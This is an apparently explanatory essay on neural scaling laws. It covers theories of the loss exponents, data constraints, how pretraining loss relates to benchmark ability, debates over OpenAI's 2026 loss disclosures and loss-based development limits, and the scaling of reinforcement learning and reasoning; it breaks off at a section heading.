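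If the regions are cubes with sides of length s, filling the space takes about s^(−d) of them, and the number of parameters must grow at the same rate. A straight-line approximation to a smooth function has an error proportional to s² within each cube. The loss depends on the square of that error, so it is proportional to s⁴. Putting the two together gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the side of each cube takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the loss falls slowly when d is large. This is also why the trend covers such a wide range of model sizes.

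The prediction worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks with a known number of inputs, but less well for language. The 2020 parameter exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, whereas Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside a GPT-type model. The larger Chinchilla exponent implies fewer than 12, which makes the gap much wider. These gaps do not contradict the theory, because it sets only a lower bound of 4/d on the exponent, where d is the number of dimensions.

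*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data and tested it on image classifiers. For images, at least, the slope depends on the input data. Merging the image categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, but adding noise to the images or switching to different ones changed it considerably.

### Crowded representations

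Another group of theories traces the exponent to the network. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, or a direction in m-dimensional space, where m is the model's width. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the width is at most a few thousand, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. They have to overlap, which researchers call superposition, and each token interferes slightly with the others.

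*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) connects this crowding to the loss. In an m-dimensional space, the squared overlaps between a direction of length 1 and the m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. When many directions are spread evenly through the space, the squared overlap between any two is also about 1/m. If interference from these overlaps causes the errors, the loss should fall as 1/m.

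The test used a small network that compressed artificial data and then reconstructed it. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the theory of separate skills. When it stored all the features by letting them overlap, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width, for several different frequency patterns. This rule failed only when a few features were far more common than the rest. In four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the fitted exponent for width was 0.91, close to the value of 1 that the rule implies.

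That match is suggestive, but the direct measurements of overlap come from the layer that produces the output probabilities. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these measurements do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

*Neural Scaling Universality* explains its exponents of one third by combining this result with two others. One is that errors also fall in proportion to 1/depth, because successive layers make similar corrections whose errors partly average out. The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to width squared times depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1/width falls as N^(−1/3).

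The other result concerns training time. Networks use a function called softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities, and a confident prediction requires large scores. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, show how this slows learning. Let s be the typical size of the scores and t the training time. When s is large, the remaining errors come from close calls between the top two options, and their contribution to the loss shrinks as 1/s. Training increases s at a rate set by the slope of the loss:

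ds/dt ∝ 1/s²

The solution is s ∝ t^(1/3), so the loss falls as t^(−1/3). If every step uses fresh text, training time is roughly proportional to D, so the data exponent is also one third.

In the Pythia models, the training part of the loss fell with exponents near one third. The growing scores were in the attention layers, which also use softmax to select earlier tokens. To check that the output layer was not the cause, the team trained a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's raw output scores, bypassing the final softmax. The loss still fell slowly, with an exponent near one third.

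### Two tests on sequences and text

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They built a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links and generated sequences by walking along links chosen with equal probability. Neither the points nor the steps between them had power-law frequencies. Small transformers, the standard type of language model, then learned to predict the next point.

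The loss still followed power laws. A power law fitted the data with about 24 times less squared error than an exponential curve when dataset size varied, and about seven times less when parameter count varied. The team then trained two-layer transformers on text that, at each stage, more closely resembled real language.

| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
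| Tokens chosen using only the previous token, with probabilities from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not, although the slope still depends on the data. This weakens the theory of separate skills as a general explanation, but skill frequencies could still set the slope for language. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) shows that word frequencies are enough to produce a scaling law in a simple model that looks only at the previous token, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on real text. Several mechanisms can evidently produce the same kind of curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

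*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the data exponent from measurements of text. Its theory uses two regularities. The relationship between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−δ). The next token also becomes easier to predict as the context length n grows, with the uncertainty falling toward its floor as n^(−γ).

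With D tokens of training text, random noise in the measured relationships is about D^(−1/2). A model can detect a relationship at distance n only if n^(−δ) is larger than this noise. The longest usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2δ)). Substituting that length into the formula for uncertainty gives

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2δ))

Here E is the irreducible loss. The team measured both exponents on two collections of text and then trained models on each.

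| Text | γ | δ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

The predictions matched the measured slopes without any adjustment to the learning curves. However, Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models to measure γ, because counting every long context in a text is impractical. Different kinds of model gave similar values. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the theory applies to models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts thousands of times longer.

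The predicted exponents are far below one third. With an exponent of 0.141, ten times as much data cuts the reducible loss by 28%, compared with 54% for an exponent of one third. Liu and colleagues object that the analysis of the training results ignored the irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this omission can reduce a fitted exponent by more than half.

*Neural Scaling Universality* suggests that both theories may be right about different stages of training. The statistics of the text set the slope early on, when predictions are spread over many tokens, and softmax sets it later, when predictions become confident. This would explain why the original and corrected Chinchilla data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, are close to one third. The idea is still a conjecture, which could be tested directly by changing the statistics of the text and checking whether the late slope changes.

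### Repeated, selected and synthetic text

All of these theories describe training on a steady supply of similar text. In practice, developers can run out of new text, choose it more carefully or generate it.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition in about 400 training runs. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

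D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Four passes through a text are worth 3.7 passes through new text of the same length, so the loss is almost the same. Forty passes are worth about 15, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4. On a chart of loss against training tokens, the curve follows the usual line at first and then flattens.

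*Neural Scaling Universality* is more hopeful. If the slow growth of softmax scores limits training, the number of steps matters more than the amount of unique text, so developers could keep reusing a large and varied collection. The paper does not test this with repeated text, and the limit Muennighoff and colleagues found counts against the strong version of the claim.

Selecting text can have the opposite effect. Cagnetta and colleagues cite Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who beat power-law scaling in theory and in experiments by curating the training data. Random samples become wasteful as a model improves, because most new examples repeat what it can already predict.

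Under the theory of separate skills, data selection could change the slope. With random sampling, a model needs a great deal of text to learn rare skills. If a developer could supply equal numbers of examples for each skill, the number of skills learned would grow in proportion to D, and the excess loss would fall as D^(−α) instead of D^(−α/(α+1)). With the Chinchilla parameter exponent, the data exponent would rise from 0.258 to 0.348. The developer would need a reliable way to recognize useful examples and a large pool to choose from. If *Neural Scaling Universality* is right, though, selection would lower the loss curve without making it steeper.

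Synthetic text generated by a model can increase the supply of training text, but its value depends on the generator. In experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues, the fits implied a lowest loss of about 4.0 for text from a one-layer model, 3.8 for text from a two-layer model and 3.2 for web text. The generated text was less predictable because the small generators had missed many of the patterns in real writing. A model trained only on such text would learn the generator's probabilities, including its mistakes, and more text from the same generator would not supply the missing patterns.

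Synthetic text can offer more when it comes from a stronger generator or when a process removes wrong answers. But a low loss on synthetic text may only mean that the text is simple. The predicted exponent is higher for TinyStories than for Wikipedia, but this exponent describes how quickly a model learns short stories. It does not show that short stories are better training data for other tasks.

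### The stock of human text

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, developers would train on a dataset equivalent to the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are about a ninth of the central estimate.

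At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. This would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, or 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. Developers who train smaller models far past the compute-optimal point would use all 300 trillion tokens with much less compute.

### Extrapolating a fitted law

A scaling law describes one training recipe over the range its developers tested. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that such a law can summarize observations without fully explaining their cause. Changing the recipe can change the exponent even when the text stays the same. Barkeshli and colleagues got a parameter exponent of about 0.35 on web text with a standard set-up and 0.50 with a different way of scaling the initial parameters and learning rates.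 However, the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size.

In nearly all the team's experiments, the constants also changed noticeably when they fitted a different part of the curve. When they fitted the Chinchilla results separately for each model size, most of the data exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6. The effect of a small difference in the exponent grows quickly under extrapolation. With a thousand times more data, an exponent of 0.3 leaves 13% of the original data-limited loss, while an exponent of 0.4 leaves 6%.

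The theories also differ on why a trend might end. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a model might exhaust the main dimensions of its data and then improve only by resolving much finer ones. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that widening models is becoming inefficient, and expect depth to matter more above about 70 billion parameters. *Neural Scaling Universality* predicts that the exponents will stay the same as long as the underlying mechanisms do. None of these theories guarantees that the trend will hold for a leading laboratory's next model.

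## What a lower loss says about a model's abilities

A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how well the next model will predict text. Better prediction does not guarantee that the model will solve more problems or be more useful, though discussions of scale often treat the three as the same. Loss is the model's prediction error, averaged over every token of some text held back from training. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model gets right. Usefulness is the value of the model's work to someone with a job to do, which also depends on how long the job is and how much checking the work needs.

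A model's loss, its ability to solve problems and its usefulness can each change without the others. If a model gets better at predicting commas, its loss falls but it solves no more problems. It can solve many more at the same loss if it learns to reason at length before answering. A model that solves very hard problems may still not be useful for ordinary ones. The newsletter *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model. It also reported that many models remain poor at basic office tasks.

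### Smooth loss and sudden scores

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. On six such tasks, they found that the loss was already falling in models whose accuracy was still close to chance.

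Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and errors at different steps are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table shows six models, each ten percentage points more accurate per step than the one before.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step (−ln p) | Average number of steps right | Share of tasks completed |
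|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.71 | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| 59% | 0.53 | 5.9 | 0.5% |
| 69% | 0.37 | 6.9 | 2.4% |
| 79% | 0.24 | 7.9 | 9.5% |
| 89% | 0.12 | 8.9 | 31% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

The loss falls steadily and the average number of correct steps increases in a straight line. The share of completed tasks barely changes across the first three models, then rises from 31% to 90% between the last two. The first model would probably score zero on a 100-question test, and the second might too, in which case the scores alone would show no progress between them.

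Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most reported cases of emergence come from scoring rules of this kind. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported for BIG-bench appeared under two rules. One gives credit only for an answer that matches the correct text exactly, and the other only for choosing the right option from a list. When the team scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, the improvement became smooth. Larger test sets also showed that small models did slightly better than chance on problems they had seemed unable to solve.

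This explains why a curve can look abrupt, but the abruptness still matters. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with a single wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score may be closer to what matters than the smooth one. A developer who wants advance warning can watch the smooth measure, but still has to work out how much it must improve before the model can complete whole tasks.

Scoring rules may not fully explain emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models at equal loss instead of equal size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Models with the same loss did equally well on the tasks, regardless of their number of parameters or amount of training data. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. These results suggest that loss is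 a better guide to ability than size, and that emergence is more than an illusion. The models all shared the same training text, tokenizer and design, so the results do not justify using loss to compare models from different laboratories.

### Predicting task scores from loss

The table also suggests that taking logarithms can make scores predictable. The logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of p, so the sudden curve becomes smooth again. OpenAI used this method before it finished GPT-4. It averaged the negative logarithm of the pass rate over a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This average fell approximately as a power of compute, and OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's result from models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. On individual problems, though, performance sometimes got worse as models grew.

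In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's accuracy on a task in two steps. They used the model's parameter count and amount of training data to predict its loss on the task's correct answers, and then used that loss to predict accuracy. With small models that took 1% of the target models' compute, they predicted the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter and a 13-billion-parameter model to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks.

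Averages over many tasks are even more regular. Across 31 public models from different organizations, the average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning rises almost in a straight line with how well a model compresses text it was not trained on.

Results for single tasks are much less orderly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found a predictable trend in only 39% of them. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear pattern. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend completely. The models had fewer than 7 billion parameters, and small models often score near chance, where any trend is hard to see. Even so, a developer who predicts performance on a single task by extending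 a trend line is taking a considerable risk.

In a follow-up paper, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) explained why a lower loss on the right answer may not raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test. The score depends on whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than each wrong one, and the loss on the right answer doesn't show how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and its closest rival 0.25, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The loss falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the larger model chooses the wrong option. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step in calculating accuracy from raw probabilities weakened the relationship with scale.

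A model's abilities depend on its design and training text as well as its size. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), by Emmy Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, analyzed 92 open models and first predicted their benchmark scores from size and number of training tokens alone. Adding details of the design and the training text improved the predictions by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. One such detail was the share of computer code in the training text, and a share of 15% to 25% gave the best balance between language tasks and coding tasks. Loss reflects some of these effects, since better text and better designs lower it, but it is a single average and cannot show when an improvement on code has offset a decline on prose.

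### Larger models that did worse

On some tasks, better prediction of ordinary text makes a model more likely to fail. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find such tasks and published eleven in *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better*. In one, the model must end a famous saying with a specified word other than the usual one, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models wrote "fonder" more often than smaller ones did, because they had better learned the saying as it appears in nearly every text.

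These trends did not always last. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested larger Google models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* and found that performance still worsened with size on only four of the eleven tasks. On six others, it worsened at first and then improved as the models grew. OpenAI saw the same reversal with GPT-4 on a task about judging bets, in which smaller models were misled by whether the bet paid off. Extrapolating a decline in performance is therefore no safer than extrapolating an improvement.

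### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026, Pachocki released the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a good compressor. If so, progress in compression is the thing to track.

The figures come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks another wave of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

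These small differences compound over a text. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.48, and 0.76 to 2.14. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, so the later model gives the actual passage a probability e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) times higher. That could plausibly matter a great deal for a long program or proof, whose parts must all fit together. But the average loss does not show which tokens the improvement came from.

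The list of abilities beside the losses was also drawn up after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the objection of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A developer who knew in 2023 that a model would reach a loss of 0.76 could not have used that number to predict that it would do new mathematics. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is at least a testable forecast, although "transformative" leaves much room for judgment.

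### The acceleration of 2026

Mowshowitz noticed that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. From GPT-5.3 onward, the loss fell quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published data on 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

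METR estimates the jump at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR later made a comparison with Anthropic's loss and found that it also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was unusually flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

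That flat stretch supports a less dramatic explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements and used the computing power it had built up, the loss would fall steeply for a while without any lasting change in the pace of research. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

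Measures of ability show no matching break. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, and METR's own index both stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll reports that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note of December 5. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens to work on a problem. Better use of output tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI improved mainly its models' use of output tokens until 2025 and mainly pretraining afterwards, total ability could have risen steadily while the loss stayed flat and then fell steeply.

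The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis fits well with Mowshowitz's account of 2023 to 2025. It also fits Epoch AI's finding that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length.

The curve could be partly an artifact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-back dataset is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspected that the shape of the graph came from the way OpenAI measured it. One worry was the choice of test text, because recent models train on more code and their loss on code could fall faster than on other writing.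 Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but does not rule it out.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

In a reply on December 4, Kaplan compared loss directly with ability, calling loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objected to treating it as a measure of the finished product. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, tabulates the examples using Anthropic's version of a capability index.

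| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. The main reason is that o1 and o3, unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, went through extensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite having nearly the same loss.

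The examples show that loss alone doesn't determine ability, not that loss is unimportant. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o reasons at length, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher, as one would expect from its lower loss. Anthropic's published loss curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the November model combined a large drop in loss with a marked jump in ability over Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

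A handful of chosen pairs cannot settle how much of a model's ability comes from each source. In a LessWrong post of November 30, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated it statistically. The sample consisted of 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and release dates from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text newer than any of their training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula of this form:

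ECI score = a − b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain in ability among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the period, so ability at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast, with a range of 35% to 75%. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

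Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Lower loss closely tracks greater ability, but about half the pace of progress would have continued with no improvement in loss. That estimate covers everything else that changed over time, including better post-training, longer reasoning and possibly training aimed at the benchmarks. Analyses restricted to models from a single laboratory gave noticeably different results, though their margins of error always included 52%.

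To test the worry about code, Ivanov also measured loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three measures agreed closely, and the main result hardly depended on which one Ivanov used. This is good evidence that loss on code is not generally misleading, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's graph. OpenAI used one small collection of its own code, whereas each of Ivanov's measures combined three datasets, and single datasets did not always agree so well. Ivanov's sample also included none of OpenAI's leading models.

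At those laboratories, ability at a fixed loss has at times grown much faster than the 6.9 points a year in Ivanov's sample. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 eleven months apart, and the 22-point gap between them works out to about 24 points a year. Anthropic's index is not the ECI, but the two give similar scores for o1 (142.5 and 142.7) and o3 (149 and 147). The rate is probably near the upper end, because reasoning models arrived during this period and Kaplan chose the pair to make a point.

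### A limit based on loss

These disagreements matter in practice because Pachocki proposed using loss as a basis for slowing AI development. As Kaplan describes the plan, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Shortly before the proposal, according to Kahn, METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, probably because of AI, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed.

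A limit based on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute, which grows weaker each year as developers find ways to get more from the same compute. A loss limit counts an improvement equally whether it comes from a better method or a bigger machine. A METR employee, whom Mowshowitz quotes under the name Tenobrus, preferred loss to compute for this reason but doubted that loss was exactly the right measure.

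The first of Kaplan's drawbacks, as oaoage lists them, is that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, the easiest remaining way to make a model stronger, and Kaplan thinks this could be the more dangerous route. If Ivanov's estimate carries over to the leading laboratories, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over exactly, since laboratories would put more effort into whatever the limit left free. Halving the pace might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount.

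The measure can also be manipulated. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur there, yet it can be as capable as any other model. A less obvious trick would be to mix the model's probabilities, weighted at nine-tenths, with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, weighted at one-tenth. Every probability is then at least nine-tenths of what it was, so the loss rises by no more than −ln 0.9, or 0.105. That maximum is more than two-thirds of the gap in loss between GPT-4 and the model that did new mathematics. But the most likely token stays the same at every position, so software that always picks it would produce exactly the same answers.

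An inspector with access to the model could catch anything that crude. Ordinary choices would be harder to police. The mix of training data and the format of the test text both change the measured loss, and a developer can defend either choice on other grounds. A shared test would need a fixed text, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer, and some assurance that nobody had trained on the text or otherwise tailored a model to it.

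Kaplan prefers a combination of measures covering overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also mentions measurements besides loss, so he and Kaplan differ mainly on how much weight to give loss. A combination is harder to manipulate than a single number, but ability tests also have weaknesses. The scale of a capability index depends on the statistical model behind it, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

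### Whether predicting words is understanding

Some critics of scaling reject loss as a measure of intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, tested GPT-3 on everyday situations in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). Given a story in which a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 wrote that the person died. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together without learning about the world they describe. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predict words, which is not the same as the deep comprehension that real AI would need.

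Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the narrower argument in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) that scaling laws describe only the fall in perplexity, which hardly matters to users. They argued that users care about new abilities, and that no law governs when those appear. Past success therefore did not guarantee that larger models would keep gaining abilities.

Marcus's distinction between prediction and comprehension is correct by definition, but it was a poor guide to what models would be able to do. Proving the Riemann hypothesis requires more than plausibly rearranging familiar sentences, and Pachocki's figures link new results in mathematics to a lower loss on text prediction, the task Marcus thought irrelevant. One can still use "understanding" for something that no text predictor could have, perhaps because it requires experience of the world, but we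 can no longer infer that a model without it is unable to do original intellectual work.

A model's mistakes partly reflect its training objective. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The procedure is the same in both cases, so a system that simply followed it would do equally well on both. The models that later succeeded in mathematics did not rely on prediction alone, since their developers added reinforcement learning and let them reason at length.

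Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better. Lourie and colleagues found erratic trends, and nobody forecast which abilities would accompany a loss of 0.76. Both findings support the claim that no law ties particular abilities to scale. But Narayanan and Kapoor went too far in calling perplexity more or less irrelevant to users. Among models with similar post-training, average ability across many tasks follows loss closely, so a developer who lowers the loss can expect a better model overall but cannot tell in advance which abilities will improve.

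## Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

Much of the ability that pretraining loss does not measure comes from compute used for reinforcement learning after pretraining and for longer reasoning at inference, before the model answers. Laboratories now scale both uses of compute, and researchers have begun to fit curves to them as they did for pretraining.

### One step of reinforcement learning

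*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up for mathematics. At each step, an 8-billion-parameter model receives 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each, or 768 in all. Each attempt can use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and up to 2,048 for the solution. A program checks the final answer and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

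The training program then compares the attempts at each problem. In the basic version of the method, it calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the problem) / standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The program shifts the parameters to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The updated model then attempts the next 48 problems. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

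The reward depends only on the final answer, yet this training tends to produce long reasoning. A longer attempt gives the model more computation and lets it build on the steps it has already written. Suppose eight of the 16 attempts were short and gave one right answer, while the other eight were long and gave three. The advantages of the short attempts add up to −2.3 and those of the long ones to +2.3, so the training update makes long attempts more likely. Training also favors habits such as checking a result when they lead to more right answers.

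Khatri and colleagues had to limit the length of the model's reasoning, because very long attempts make training unstable. When the reasoning became too long, their software inserted a sentence saying that time was up. Before RL, they had fine-tuned the model on examples of written-out reasoning, so RL strengthened a behavior that the model already had.

### The o1 curves

OpenAI publicized both kinds of scaling in September 2024, when it announced its first reasoning model, o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and more thinking time. Two charts showed o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, rising in nearly straight lines as compute increased.

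The compute axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI had left off the numbers. A straight line on such a chart has the form

score = a + b × log₁₀ C

where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same number of points, b, and each further gain of that size costs ten times as much as the one before.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimated that each chart covered about a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, longer reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, so the RL line was about half as steep. The table applies these slopes to a model that starts at 20%.

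| Compute relative to the start | Score with longer reasoning | Score with more RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 100 | 80% | 50% |
| 1,000 | | 65% |
| 10,000 | | 80% |

The lines cannot stay straight forever, because no score can exceed 100%. They are probably the middle of an S-shaped curve. Ord's earlier essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) points out that running an ordinary model many times and keeping the best answer also gives a nearly straight line between 20% and 80%. The shape of the o1 chart therefore doesn't show that long reasoning is better than repeated sampling, although Ord guessed that it was.

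The upper end of such a line can be very expensive. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, OpenAI's later model o3 scored 88% at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle. An untrained person could solve one for about $3. Ord expected the computing cost of a given result to fall about fourfold a year, which would close that gap in five years. Most of the expected fall came from better methods, which alone would cut costs about threefold a year. The threefold rate came from data on training, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) later estimated a similar rate for inference from the prices of open models.

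### What a millionfold increase would buy

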